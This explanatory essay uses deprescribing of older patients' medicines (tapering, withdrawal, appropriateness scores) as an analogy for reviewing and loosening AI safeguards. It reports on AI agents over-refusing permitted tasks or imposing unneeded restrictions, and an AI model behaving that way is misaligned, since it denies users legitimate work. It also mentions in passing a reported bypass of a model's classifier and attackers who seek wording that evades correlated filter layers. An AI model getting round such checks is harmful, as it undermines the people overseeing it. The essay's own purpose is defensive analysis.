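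Lin also reports that those who stopped had no better quality of life, no fewer symptoms and no better day-to-day function. The best reasons for this woman to stop would therefore be personal, such as aching muscles or having too many tablets to manage. Her goals matter too, because the statin offers her less than the headline suggests if she mostly fears a stroke. *Statins deliver for the over-70s*, in The Medical Republic, reports that STAREE's rate of heart attacks fell from 5.0 to 2.9 per 1,000 people per year, but the rate of strokes fell only from 5.1 to 4.4, which could be chance.

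The expert guideline Lin describes suggests that most people over 65 who are not near the end of life continue statins, though some will reasonably choose to stop. The decision is close for this woman, so the statin is a much weaker candidate for stopping than the stomach protector or the nitrate.

### Two indices that help with a whole list

Reviewing ten drugs in this much detail would take too long, so researchers have developed scores that summarise part of the judgement. For one of these, the Medication Appropriateness Index, a reviewer answers ten questions about each drug. Every answer of "inappropriate" adds 1 to 3 points, so one drug can score up to 18, and the patient's score is the total for all drugs. *Decision support software-guided medication reviews in elderly patients with polypharmacy* (Maierhöfer, Waltering and colleagues, 2022) lists the questions and their original weights.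 The last column of the table below gives a possible equivalent question for an AI safeguard.

| Question about the drug | Weight | Question about a safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Is there an indication? | 3 | Does the risk it was added to reduce still exist? |
| Does it work for the condition? | 3 | Does it reduce that risk in tests with and without it? |
| Is the dose right? | 2 | Is it too strict or too lax? |
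| Are the directions correct? | 2 | Does it apply to the right products and users? |
| Are the directions practical? | 1 | Can a blocked user tell what to do next? |
| Does it interact with another drug? | 2 | Does it clash with another safeguard? |
| Does it interact with another illness? | 2 | Does it obstruct what this product is for? |
| Does it duplicate another drug? | 1 | Would another safeguard do its work? |
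| Has it gone on for an acceptable time? | 1 | Has it outlasted the model or threat it was designed for? |
| Is it the cheapest of equally good options? | 1 | Would something cheaper do as well? |

The woman's stomach protector scores at least 4, with 3 points for the missing indication and 1 for being taken too long. Reviewers tend to agree on scores. *INtervention for Cognitive Reserve Enhancement* cites an agreement of 0.83 between a pharmacist and a physician, on a scale where 1 is perfect. But the index takes about ten minutes per drug, according to *Polypharmacy Management in the Older Adults*, which would mean 100 minutes for her. The total doesn't show which drug to change first, and none of the questions covers what she wants or how long she is likely to live.

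The score also depends on which records are available. Maierhöfer and colleagues cut the weight for a missing indication from 3 to 1 because German pharmacies often don't have the patient's diagnoses. The weights would also need to change for safeguards, because duplication adds 1 point to a drug's score but can decide whether a filter is worth having.

The Drug Burden Index covers only sedatives and anticholinergic drugs, which block a chemical messenger in the nervous system and can leave older people confused or unsteady. Wouters, van der Meer and Taxis (2016), in *Quantification of anticholinergic and sedative drug load with the Drug Burden Index*, give the formula:

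Drug Burden Index = sum over these drugs of D ÷ (δ + D)

D is the patient's daily dose of a drug, and δ is usually the drug's minimum recommended daily dose. A drug adds 0.5 at its minimum dose and 0.67 at twice that dose. It always adds less than 1, however high the dose, so two of these drugs at their minimum doses add more than a single drug at a very high dose.

Wouters and colleagues reviewed 21 studies and found that people with higher scores consistently had more falls. They also had more hospital admissions in five of the six studies that measured admissions. In one large American cohort that Pstrągowski and colleagues describe, one extra point was associated with about as much loss of physical function as three additional illnesses. But *Relationship between drug burden and physical and cognitive functions* found no link between drug burden and either kind of function among 140 nursing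 home patients with dementia, though the dementia may have hidden one.

The index can't help with the woman's statin, which adds nothing to it, and it leaves out the benefits of the drugs it does count. It is useful for revealing a burden that builds up even when each prescription looks reasonable. AI safeguards can create a similar burden. If four filters each wrongly block 1% of harmless requests, and their errors are independent, together they block 3.9%. Someone who sends 50 harmless requests a day would be wrongly blocked about twice a day, even though each filter looks acceptable when a reviewer checks it separately.

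### What a safeguard costs

The most obvious harm of a safeguard is the legitimate work it blocks. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) measured what researchers call over-refusal in 13 models acting as agents in simulated workplaces. An agent over-refused if it declined a permitted task, or spoiled one by imposing restrictions without good reason. A second AI system played the user, sometimes an honest one and sometimes an attacker who adapted to each reply, in conversations that averaged about 15 turns.

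In preliminary results, over-refusal scores ranged from 7 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 33 for Mistral Large 3. The same two models had the lowest and highest scores for carrying out prohibited actions, 2 and 58, and the two scores rose together across most of the other models. Claude Opus 4.6 was an exception, with a fairly high 17 for over-refusal and only 4 for prohibited actions. A model that is bad at telling permitted tasks from prohibited ones will make both kinds of mistake, so frequent refusal is poor evidence of safety.

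These comparisons involve models of very different ability, so they don't show that a company could loosen the safeguards on any one model without allowing more harm. They also don't show how often people run into over-refusal in ordinary use, since the researchers designed many of the conversations to be difficult. A company would have to measure that on its own traffic by having people check a random sample of blocked requests.

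The harm done by a block varies greatly. A programmer whose request goes to a weaker model may lose two minutes, but the harm may be much greater for a nurse who needs to know about an overdose. People in distress are a particular worry. Ni and Yang (2025) argue in *Even GPT Can Reject Me* that when a sympathetic chatbot abruptly ends the conversation with a scripted warning, the person can feel rejected and become less willing to seek help. They cite OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning or intent. With the 700 million weekly users of July 2025, that would be about a million people a week.

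Ni and Yang's evidence of harm is much weaker than their estimate of how many people might be exposed to it. They offer a concept and one anonymous post, and they don't measure how often such refusals make anyone worse. They also propose keeping the restriction but having the chatbot acknowledge the person's feelings, explain the limit in plain words and offer a few safe next steps. Nobody has tested this yet. If it works, it would be like changing how a patient takes a drug to reduce nausea, and a reviewer should consider that kind of change before removing the safeguard.

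Safeguards also take money and time. A filter uses computing power on every request, including those it lets through, and staff have to maintain it and handle complaints. The delay to any one answer may be too short to notice. Hardly anyone would benefit from getting a fifth of a second back, even if those delays add up to a thousand hours a week across millions of requests.

### What a safeguard prevents

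There is much less evidence on the benefits. Bengio and colleagues say that AI-assisted scams, fraud, blackmail and sexual imagery made without consent are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited. Without knowing how much misuse there is, a company can't say what share of it a filter prevents.

Companies can count the requests a filter blocks, but that is a bit like judging a statin by how far it lowers cholesterol. In the STAREE trial, the statin lowered cholesterol and prevented heart attacks but did not significantly lengthen the time people lived free of dementia and disability. A filter could likewise block thousands of requests for phishing emails without reducing fraud, if the people it refused wrote the emails themselves or used another model.

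A trial like STAREE for safeguards would mean removing a filter for a random half of users and counting the resulting harm. That might be acceptable for a filter on swearing, but hardly for one on nerve agents. For dangerous subjects, companies have to test what the model would answer without the filter, then guess what someone would do with the answer.

Time to benefit also has a rough equivalent for AI safeguards. A monitoring system that needs two months of records before it can recognise suspicious accounts will do little for a model that the company plans to retire in three months. A filter that works from the first day could still be worth adding.

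### A filter with invented numbers

In an invented example, a filter blocks 50,000 requests a week. Staff check a sample and estimate that 49,000 are harmless and 1,000 harmful. They run the harmful ones through the system with the filter off and find that the other layers, such as the model's own refusals, would catch 900.

The filter seems to stop 1,000 harmful requests a week, but its marginal benefit is only 100. To get it, the company wrongly blocks 49,000 requests, or 490 for each extra harmful one it stops. In general:

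Break-even = wrongful blocks that removal would end ÷ extra harmful requests that removal would let through

Removing the filter is worthwhile only if letting one harmful request through does less damage than 490 wrongful blocks. If each wrongful block wastes two minutes, 490 of them waste a little over 16 hours of people's time, which is surely worse than one more insulting poem.

The answer is sensitive to what the rest of the system does:

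| Situation | Wrongful blocks that removal would end | Extra harmful requests let through | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other layers would catch 900 of the 1,000 | 49,000 | 100 | 490 |
| They would catch 990 | 49,000 | 10 | 4,900 |
| They would catch 800 | 49,000 | 200 | 245 |
| They would catch 900, but also block 9,000 of the harmless requests | 40,000 | 100 | 400 |
| The other layers have gone too | 49,000 | 1,000 | 49 |

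In the last row, the filter works exactly as before, but the case for removing it is ten times weaker because no other safeguard backs it up. If two teams at a company review two overlapping safeguards in the same month, each team could correctly find that its own safeguard adds little while the other remains. If both teams then remove their safeguards, the company loses the protection of both.

The calculation is most useful when the result is far from the break-even point. If one harmful request does about as much damage as five wrongful blocks, the reviewer should remove the filter even if the estimates are wrong by a factor of ten. If it does as much damage as about 300 or 600 wrongful blocks, the estimates are too imprecise to show whether the filter should be removed, and the reviewer would do better to make it more accurate.

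### When harm is rare and catastrophic

The break-even figure must be compared with the average damage from a harmful request, and a very rare disaster can account for most of that average. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a disaster does as much damage as ten billion wrongful blocks. If one in a million harmful requests let through led to a disaster, the average damage per request would equal that of 10,000 wrongful blocks, so the filter should clearly stay. If the chance were one in 100 million, the average would be 100 and the filter should go.

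The reviewer could not learn from experience which estimate of the risk is right. About 5,200 extra harmful requests would get through each year, so even at the higher estimate a disaster would happen about once in 190 years. STAREE could measure the benefit of a statin because its participants had 709 cardiovascular events. For a filter against biological weapons, the decision depends on a risk that nobody can measure, and a reviewer who enters a best guess will get a result that looks far more precise than it is. It is safer to work out how small the risk would have to be for removal to make sense, and then ask whether anyone has good grounds for believing it is that small. Here it would have to be below about one in 20 million.

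### When layers fail together

The estimate that other layers would catch 900 of the 1,000 comes from ordinary traffic, much of it from people who are not trying very hard. A skilled attacker looks for wording that gets past every layer at once. If the filter misses 10% of an attacker's attempts, the other layers together miss 10%, and their failures are independent, only 1% of attempts get past both. But if the company trained them on the same examples, they may miss mostly the same attempts, and the share that gets past both could be close to 10%.

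Testing single requests can hide this problem. Asif and colleagues found that some agents went wrong only after several safe steps, so layers that do well on isolated questions may still fail over a long conversation. The 100 requests that only the filter catches may come from the most capable people. If so, each could do far more damage than the average request among the 1,000, and a reviewer who used that average would undervalue the filter.

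### When a safeguard looks idle because it deters

A filter may receive few harmful requests because people know it is there. If removing the hypothetical filter brought back people who had given up, and harmful requests rose from 1,000 to 5,000 a week, the other layers would let 500 through at the same catch rate. The break-even figure would fall from 490 to 98. The reviewer could not have found this in the filter's own records, which don't include people who never try.

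Deterrence can also make a filter look better than it is, because some of the people it deters will use a different model. In those cases, the filter protects the company's reputation more than it protects the public. Commenting on the bypass reported in June, Anthropic said that weaker models could find the same software flaws, which points to the same problem. A reviewer can partly check for this by trying the blocked requests on other publicly available models. If those models answer them just as well, the filter is probably preventing less harm than its marginal benefit suggests.

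## Removing medicines and safeguards in stages

A pharmacist reviewing a patient's medicines often finds several that could be stopped and has to decide which to stop first. Under the ranking step in Scott and colleagues' protocol, the 84-year-old woman would probably stop her stomach protector first, because she can restart it the next day if she gets heartburn. The nitrate would come soon after. The antidepressant may be just as unnecessary by now, but withdrawing it could take months, so it would come later unless she is keen to stop it. The statin would come near the end because it is the least clear-cut decision.

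The pharmacist has to undo the patient's prescribing cascade in order, starting with the calcium-channel blocker, rather than rank each drug separately. If changing that drug clears the swelling, the pharmacist can stop the diuretic. The pharmacist should then stop the potassium tablets too, because without the diuretic they could push the patient's potassium too high.

That is an exception to the rule of withdrawing one drug at a time. Suppose she stopped the nitrate and lowered her antidepressant dose in the same week, then felt tightness in her chest. It could be angina that the nitrate had been controlling, or anxiety from the lower dose, and the pharmacist wouldn't know which change to reverse. But withdrawing drugs one at a time is slow. Five drugs at a month each take five months, and some drugs need much longer than a month.

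An AI company can sometimes avoid the wait because it has many users, while the pharmacist has one patient. It could remove one filter for some users, a second filter for others and both for a third group, and keep both for a fourth. Comparing the groups would show what each removal does, and whether removing both does more damage than the sum of the separate effects. This works for common, mild harms such as rude answers. For rare harms the groups would be too small to show anything, so the company should return to removing one safeguard at a time.

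### Which drugs can stop at once

A drug needs tapering mainly when the body has adapted to it. The body doesn't adapt this way to a statin, so a patient can stop taking it all at once. With benzodiazepines, the brain's receptors become less responsive over time, and stopping suddenly can cause seizures. *Joint Clinical Practice Guideline on Benzodiazepine Tapering* (Brunner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) stresses that this physical dependence is an expected result of regular use and is different from addiction. Opioids, beta blockers and antidepressants also usually need tapering.

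The same drug may need a taper in one case and not in another. Many people who have taken a low dose of a benzodiazepine for less than a month can stop without a taper, but dependence can develop within weeks, and doctors have no reliable way to predict who will have difficulty stopping. Doctors may also have to stop a drug quickly, even one that normally needs tapering, if it is doing serious harm. NHS Scotland's *Considerations for reduction and/or stopping an antidepressant* gives the example of serotonin syndrome, a rare and dangerous reaction to too much serotonin.

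Brunner and colleagues wrote their guideline for ten American medical organisations. It suggests these rates:

| Situation | Size and timing of cuts |
|---|---|
| Usual starting pace | 5–10% every 2–4 weeks |
| Strong dependence likely, for example after more than a year on a high dose | About 5% at first, then 5–10% every 6–8 weeks or slower |
| Lower dose, taken for less than about 3 months | 10–25% |
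| Usual upper limit for anyone | 25% every 2 weeks |

If each cut is a percentage of the original dose, tapering to zero at the usual pace takes between 20 weeks (10% every two weeks) and 80 weeks (5% every four weeks). The clinician checks for symptoms at every cut, and slows down or pauses if they are significant. Cuts should get smaller towards the end, when many patients find the process hardest. Some patients never get to zero, and Brunner and colleagues accept a lower dose as a good result if its benefits now justify its risks.

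These numbers come mostly from expert consensus. Only three of the recommendations rest on studies (ten in total, of low quality), and the panel found no direct comparison of different tapering strategies. Trials have typically used faster, fixed schedules, and many patients dropped out. *Pharmacological principles for safe benzodiazepine and Z-drug dose reduction* (Horowitz, Lamberson and colleagues, 2026) describes one trial that cut patients' doses each week by a quarter of the original dose. Withdrawal symptoms prevented 32% of patients on long-acting benzodiazepines and 42% of those on short-acting ones from stopping.

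Horowitz and colleagues prefer the approach of NICE, which writes clinical guidance for England's health service. NICE suggests cutting 5–10% of the most recent dose, so the cuts shrink as the dose does. Someone on 40 mg of diazepam would begin with cuts of 2–4 mg and finish with cuts of 0.5–1 mg. After seven cuts of 10%, this patient would still be on nearly half the original dose, and it would take 22 cuts to reach a tenth of it. Cutting by a percentage never brings the dose to zero, so someone has to choose the final dose before stopping altogether.

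### Why the last small dose may matter most

The argument for shrinking cuts is best known from antidepressants. Horowitz and Taylor (2019), in *Tapering of SSRI treatment to mitigate withdrawal symptoms*, looked at brain scans of people taking SSRIs, the most common type. These drugs block serotonin transporters, the proteins that clear the chemical messenger serotonin from the gaps between nerve cells. The share of transporters blocked follows a curve:

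E = Emax × D ÷ (D + ED50)

E is the share of transporters blocked and D is the daily dose. Emax is the largest share the drug could block at any dose, and ED50 is the dose that produces half of Emax. Each extra milligram blocks many more transporters at low doses but few more at high doses, where most are already blocked. The Drug Burden Index has the same shape.

*Management of the antidepressant withdrawal syndrome* (Horowitz, 2024) gives figures for the SSRI citalopram that fit the formula with an Emax of about 92% and an ED50 of about 2.9 mg. At 20 mg the drug blocks 92 × 20 ÷ 22.9, or about 80%, of transporters, and at 5 mg it blocks 92 × 5 ÷ 7.9, or about 58%. A patient going from 20 mg to 5 mg therefore cuts the dose by three-quarters but reduces the effect by only about a quarter.

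Rearranging the formula gives the dose needed for any chosen effect:

D = ED50 × E ÷ (Emax − E)

The table compares four equal cuts in dose with four equal cuts in effect. The falls are in percentage points of transporters blocked.

| Cut | Equal cuts in dose | Fall in effect | Equal cuts in effect | Fall in effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 15 mg | 3 | 20 to 5.4 mg | 20 |
| 2 | 15 to 10 mg | 6 | 5.4 to 2.2 mg | 20 |
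| 3 | 10 to 5 mg | 13 | 2.2 to 0.8 mg | 20 |
| 4 | 5 mg to none | 58 | 0.8 mg to none | 20 |

If a patient reduces the dose in equal steps, the last cut removes nearly 20 times as much effect as the first. The patient could find the first three cuts easy, feel terrible after the fourth and conclude that the depression had come back. Tapering in steps of equal effect is called hyperbolic tapering, after the shape of the curve relating dose to effect.

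In practice the cuts would be smaller than 20 points. If each removed about 10 points, the patient would need eight cuts. PsychiatryOnline reports that Horowitz and Taylor recommend two to four weeks between cuts, so the whole taper would take 16 to 32 weeks. The last doses are far smaller than the smallest tablet, so the patient would probably need a liquid form of the drug.

The curve is less certain at low doses, which matter most to the argument. Sørensen, Ruhé and Munkholm (2021), in *The relationship between dose and serotonin transporter occupancy of antidepressants*, gathered 17 scanning studies with 294 participants. For citalopram, they found only six measurements at 5 mg or below, two each at 1, 2.5 and 5 mg. Other antidepressants gave similar curves, so the general shape is more believable than any exact dose in the table. A bigger limitation is that the scans measure the share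 of transporters blocked, not how people feel. Sørensen and colleagues describe a rapid fall in that share only as a postulated cause of withdrawal symptoms.

Horowitz also has a commercial interest in the method. He disclosed in *Antidepressant Withdrawal and Helping Patients to Stop Safely* (2022) that he co-founded a digital clinic that offers supported hyperbolic tapering.

### What trials say about going slowly

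The Mental Elf's *Stopping antidepressants safely* summarises the broadest evidence, an analysis of 76 randomised trials with 17,379 people who had wholly or partly recovered from depression or anxiety. People who tapered over more than four weeks with psychological support were about half as likely to relapse as people who stopped abruptly (a relative risk of 0.52), and the result was almost the same for people who stayed on their usual dose (0.51). But slow tapering without the support was not clearly better than stopping abruptly, even when the taper lasted more than 12 weeks.

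The analysis does not establish that slow tapering alone is useless. Only 5% of participants had psychological support, so the trials provide little evidence of how much that support adds. The analysis also grouped tapers by length, not shape, and counted relapses. Its data on withdrawal symptoms, which hyperbolic tapering is supposed to reduce, were scarce and often poor.

There is little direct evidence on hyperbolic tapering. *Outcomes of hyperbolic tapering of antidepressants* (van Os and Groot, 2023) reports on 608 people in a Dutch study who rated their symptoms daily, most of whom had tried to stop before and failed. Withdrawal was limited, and it was worse in people who tapered faster. However, the study did not assign tapering speeds at random, and the 608 came from a pool of 3,956 people who had received the tapering medication. For benzodiazepines, Horowitz and colleagues acknowledge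 that no randomised trial has compared hyperbolic with linear tapering.

Many people may not need a slow taper. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Antidepressant discontinuation does not cause severe symptoms in most people, study finds* reports a 2025 analysis of 29 trials. A week after stopping, people had an average of one more symptom, from a list of 43, than people who hadn't stopped. Even with an average that low, a minority could still feel very ill, and a slow taper is meant for them.

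Researchers disagree more openly about antipsychotics. *Helping people to discontinue antipsychotics*, a 2025 review, reports that gradual tapering lowers the risk of relapse, but not if the taper lasts only a few weeks. *Absolute Receptor Occupancy, Not Rate of Decline, Predicts Relapse*, a reply to Horowitz, disputes the benefit. It reports that gradual tapering did no better than abrupt stopping in studies where people stopped completely. Slow cuts looked much safer in studies where people only reduced their dose, but those people were still taking enough for the drug to work. Slow tapers also keep people on a drug for longer, so in a short trial, a delayed relapse can look like a prevented one.

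A good schedule also doesn't help if the patient doesn't want it. *Structured Online Support to Inform and Assist Antidepressant Deprescribing in Primary Care* describes an earlier Dutch trial in which researchers sent GPs a tapering plan for each of 70 patients. Only 6% of those patients stopped, compared with 8% in the comparison group, and more than half rejected the advice after discussing it with their GP.

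The sensible plan for the 84-year-old woman is to taper over several months, with smaller cuts at the end. She should have someone to talk to, and the pace should depend on how she feels. Being able to pause matters more than the exact doses.

### Layers of safeguards have a similar curve

Removing AI safeguards one by one can also have growing effects. Suppose a system has four layers, each of which catches 80% of the harmful requests that reach it, and their failures are independent. Out of 10,000 harmful requests:

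| Layers left | Harmful requests that get through | Increase from the latest removal |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | – |
| 3 | 80 | 64 |
| 2 | 400 | 320 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 1,600 |
| 0 | 10,000 | 8,000 |

The mathematics differs from citalopram's, but the reviewer can make the same mistake of treating two successful removals as good evidence that a third will go well. Real layers often catch the same requests, which makes the early removals look even safer and the last one even worse.

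Unlike the pharmacist, the company can estimate its curve in advance by testing old requests on the layers that would remain. The same applies when it relaxes a single classifier. Moving the threshold from 50 to 60 might release 1,000 requests a week, while moving it from 60 to 70 might release 20,000, so the company should plan its steps by the number and kind of requests each would release.

### Short of deleting a safeguard

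A pharmacist can lower a dose, switch drugs or limit a drug to the days when the patient needs it. A company has at least as many options. The pharmacy chatbot from the earlier inventory has a filter on questions about large quantities of painkillers, which is there to prevent self-harm but also blocked staff asking about stock. The pharmacy could:

- Narrow the filter's scope so that it ignores questions about deliveries and shelf space. The instruction that tells the chatbot to answer staff in full might then be unnecessary.
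- Warn instead of blocking, by answering with a note about overdose and where to get help. This could help someone who doesn't know the danger, but it wouldn't stop someone determined.
- Use a fallback to a weaker model. This makes sense for designing a virus, where the harm depends on the model's ability. It is pointless here because a weak model can also say how many tablets are dangerous.
- Open the subject to verified users, such as pharmacists who log in with a staff account. The pharmacy then has to check identities and watch for shared passwords.
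- Run the filter silently, so that it logs what it would have blocked and lets the request through.
- Make the change by staged release, starting with a few shops, with a tested way back.

Running the filter silently gives the best evidence of what it adds, but the filter doesn't protect customers during the test. For a risk as serious as self-harm, it is better to leave the old filter on and run the narrower version silently beside it. Staff can then read the requests on which the two disagree before the change affects any customer.

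Staged release works well for finding broken features and annoyed users, but much less well for finding rare misuse. If removing a filter for everyone would let through 100 extra harmful requests a week, removing it for 1% of users would let through about one. An attacker with a hundred accounts could also search for one in the group without the filter. A rollback plan should count as tested only if somebody has switched the old filter back on with the current model and checked that it still works.

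The pharmacy would do well to combine these methods. It could run the narrower filter silently for a month, introduce it in a few shops and then everywhere, and only then remove the staff instruction. Removing the instruction first would bring back the complaints.

### How Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a case of partial removal. When the company launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked almost all biology questions. Its tests had shown that the model could give someone developing a biological weapon significant help that they couldn't find elsewhere. Anthropic accepted the many false positives it expected because the alternative was to delay the whole model for weeks or months while it built a more precise classifier.

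Doctors usually start an older patient on a low dose and raise it if necessary. Anthropic did the reverse, which is reasonable when too little protection could be catastrophic and too much is mostly a nuisance. Some users were affected much more than others. SecurityWeek reported early data showing that at least 95% of sessions ran without a fallback, but a biology student would have run into one constantly.

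Over the following weeks Anthropic rewrote the rules that tell the classifier what to block, describing the harmless uses in detail. It asked internal and external experts for comments, wrote new training examples from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the classifier still generally caught harmful requests and dual-use research, which could serve good or harmful ends. The update, announced on August 7, reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. People asking about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork should now mostly get an answer from Fable 5 itself.

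Questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a less capable model, Opus 5, so professional biologists can't use Fable 5 for research or drug development. To show why dangerous questions are hard to separate from useful ones, Anthropic points out that scientists developed the blood pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. The company has since begun a programme that gives vetted scientists access to Mythos 5.1, a newer model with looser biology safeguards.

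Anthropic narrowed the classifier's scope, kept a fallback and opened a route for verified users, without removing the safeguard. It described checks before the update but did not mention a staged release.

The change also shrank the classifier's safety margin. In June, Anthropic explained that the margin in its cybersecurity classifiers also protects against people who trick them. With a wide margin, a trick that gets only slightly past the classifier reaches requests that are probably harmless. With a thinner one, the same trick could reach something dangerous. A more accurate classifier can make up for a thinner margin, but the announcement contains no figures on how many harmful requests the old and new versions missed.

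The 85% figure doesn't show how many harmful requests still trigger a fallback. If, to use invented numbers, there had been 10,000 fallbacks a week, 100 of them for harmful requests, an 85% cut would leave 1,500, which might include all 100 harmful requests or only 40. The figure is also Anthropic's own, and the company has described it in two ways. In August it referred to biology-related fallbacks in general, but in *Made with Fable 5.1*, published on September 1, it referred to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The second measure excludes harmful requests, so even an exact figure wouldn't show how many of those still trigger a fallback.

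### The cybersecurity change in September

On September 1, Anthropic also loosened the cybersecurity safeguards when it released Fable 5.1. Users can now ask the model to find vulnerabilities in software, which the company regards as defensive work. Requests to write code that exploits them, simulate break-ins or scan compiled programs for flaws still trigger a fallback to an Opus model. Anthropic said that users of Claude Code, its programming tool, would see about 60% fewer interventions per session on average.

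In the same announcement, Anthropic also said its safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives. Part of that drop comes from allowing a category of work that the company used to block on purpose. Anthropic did not say how much came from this change and how much came from its classifiers making fewer mistakes. Even that breakdown would not measure how much harm the safeguards still prevent.

In June, the Amazon researchers had also got Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities, and Anthropic then trained the extra classifier to block their technique. About two months later, the company was openly allowing that kind of task. This may well have been right, since weaker models could find the same flaws. Anthropic also faced commercial pressure. The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models told Axios that users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions (*Anthropic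 releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*).

Before the release, Anthropic commissioned two outside organisations to test the new safeguards and found no evidence of a critical way around them. But the new model was stronger at hacking than any the company had released before, and Anthropic changed the model, the classifier and the permitted uses on the same day. If misuse rises, the company will have trouble working out which change to reverse.

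## What happens when medicines are stopped too quickly

Stopping a medicine can cause three kinds of harm. Suppose a man's systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two readings, was 170 before treatment and 140 on a drug. If he stops the drug and his pressure drifts back to 170, he has relapsed. If it jumps to 200 for a few days before settling at 170, he has had a rebound, in which the original problem comes back worse than before treatment. Tremor or sweating he never had before would be a withdrawal effect.

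A doctor needs to tell a relapse from a rebound or withdrawal effect because they call for different responses. A relapse suggests that the patient still needs treatment. A rebound or withdrawal effect shows that the patient's body had adapted to the drug, so he may be able to do without it if he comes off it more slowly. Timing is often the best clue. Withdrawal effects tend to start within days and ease soon after the patient takes the drug again, while an illness such as depression usually returns over weeks or months.

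| Drug | Main harm on stopping | Usual delay |
|---|---|---|
| Opioids | Withdrawal effects | Less than a day for short-acting drugs, a few days for long-acting ones |
| Benzodiazepines | Withdrawal effects, with rebound anxiety and sleeplessness | A day or two for short-acting drugs, a week or more for long-acting ones |
| Beta blockers | Rebound | Two days to two weeks |
| Antidepressants | Withdrawal effects, and later relapse | Days for withdrawal effects, weeks to months for relapse |
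| Antipsychotics | Relapse | Weeks to many months |
| Denosumab, for weak bones | Rebound | Seven months or more after the last injection |
| Most other blood pressure drugs | Relapse | Weeks for the pressure to rise, possibly years for a stroke |

### Opioids

Opioids quieten nerve cells, and over weeks of use the cells compensate by becoming more active. If the patient stops suddenly, the cells stay overactive for a while and cause restlessness, sweating, vomiting and pain. The patient also loses tolerance, so someone who goes back to their old dose after a few weeks, or takes heroin instead, can die from an amount they used to survive.

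In April 2019 the American drug regulator, the FDA (2019), warned doctors against suddenly stopping opioids or rapidly cutting the dose in patients who were physically dependent on them. It had received reports of serious withdrawal symptoms, uncontrolled pain, psychological distress and suicide. It added that patients in withdrawal may look for opioids elsewhere, which a doctor can mistake for addiction. These reports show that harm happens but not how often, because nobody reports the patients who taper without trouble.

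Psychiatric News' *Opioid Tapering Associated With Increased Risks of Overdose, Mental Health Crises* (2021) summarises a 2021 study in which Agnoli and colleagues estimated how often overdoses and mental health crises occurred after opioid doses were reduced. They used insurance claims for 113,618 American adults who had taken a steady dose, equivalent to at least 50 mg of morphine a day, for a year. They counted a fall of 15% or more in the average dose as a taper. After tapers there were 9.3 overdose events per 100 people per year, compared with 5.5 without a taper. There were 7.6 mental health crises, such as suicide attempts and emergency visits for depression, per 100 people per year after tapers, compared with 3.3 without. Both risks were higher when the cuts were faster or the starting dose was larger.

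The overdose figure also included emergency visits for alcohol intoxication and drug withdrawal, according to UC Davis Health's *Is reducing opioids for pain patients linked to higher rates of overdose* (2021). Some of the extra events were therefore probably withdrawal effects, which are expected after a fast taper and are usually less dangerous than an overdose.

A later study of the same insurance database found much less harm. *Comparative Effectiveness of Opioid Tapering or Abrupt Discontinuation vs No Dosage Change* (Larochelle, Lodi and colleagues, 2022) left out patients with signs of opioid misuse and counted only opioid overdoses and suicidal thoughts or attempts. Over 11 months, 1.10% of tapered patients had one of these events, compared with 0.96% of patients on a steady dose, or about one extra event for every 670 people who tapered. The increase was about one in 260 for people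 who started on 200 mg or more, and there was no clear difference for those on 50 to 89 mg.

The figure for people who stopped abruptly was 1.28%, but few people did so, and the true difference from a steady dose could be anywhere from slightly fewer events to 0.74 percentage points more. This result therefore doesn't show that stopping abruptly is safe.

### Benzodiazepines

Stopping a benzodiazepine suddenly can cause seizures. It also leaves the patient with too little of the brain's natural calming activity for a while, and the resulting anxiety and sleeplessness can be worse than the problem the drug was prescribed to treat.

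*Benzodiazepine Discontinuation and Mortality Among Patients Receiving Long-Term Benzodiazepine Therapy* (Maust, Petzold and colleagues, 2023) covers 353,576 Americans who had taken a stable dose for at least a year, and compares those who stopped within six months with those who continued. Death rates were higher among those who stopped, although the researchers had expected stopping to save lives. Among people not taking opioids, 5.5% of those who stopped died within a year, against 3.5% of those who continued. Among those also taking opioids, the figures were 6.3% and 3.9%.

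Other details make it doubtful that withdrawal caused most of these deaths. Stopping was associated with 2.1 extra deaths per 100 people not taking opioids, but with only about 0.1 extra non-fatal overdoses and 0.1 extra suicide attempts. If withdrawal were leading people to use other drugs or become suicidal, overdoses and suicide attempts would probably have risen more. But Maust and colleagues had no information on the causes of death, so they could not check whether withdrawal was responsible.

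In their tapering guideline, Brunner and colleagues suggest that many patients in this study may have stopped because their health was already failing, for example after a fall or because of liver disease or memory loss. They also point to two randomised trials of programmes to help people stop, one with no major adverse events among 303 patients and the other with one adverse event among 359. These trials are reassuring about supervised tapers but too small to rule out a modest rise in deaths. Maust and colleagues add that people who volunteer for such a trial may find it easier to stop than most long-term users.

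### Did stopping cause the harm?

Doctors do not choose at random whose doses to cut. *Trends and Rapidity of Dose Tapering Among Patients Prescribed Long-term Opioid Therapy* (Fenton, Agnoli and colleagues, 2019) found that patients with a recent overdose were 36% more likely than others to have their dose tapered. These patients would have been at high risk of another overdose at any dose.

An invented example shows how far this could distort a result. Suppose tapering has no effect on overdoses. Out of 1,000 patients, 100 are in trouble and have a 20% chance of an overdose in the next year, while the other 900 have a 3% chance. Doctors are more worried about the first group, so they taper half of it and a fifth of the second. The 230 tapered patients will have about 15 overdoses (6.7%) and the other 770 will have about 32 (4.1%), so the tapered patients have 1.6 times the risk.

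Researchers adjust for the differences they can see, such as age, dose and diagnoses. But an insurance claim doesn't show that a patient's wife has noticed him slurring his words. It also rarely shows whether the patient agreed to the taper.

Patients also have to survive long enough to start tapering, which can make tapering look safer than it is. Larochelle et al. and Maust et al. both dealt with this by putting a copy of each patient's data in every group, then dropping a copy once the patient's prescriptions no longer fitted that group. This solves the timing problem but can't show why a doctor cut the dose.

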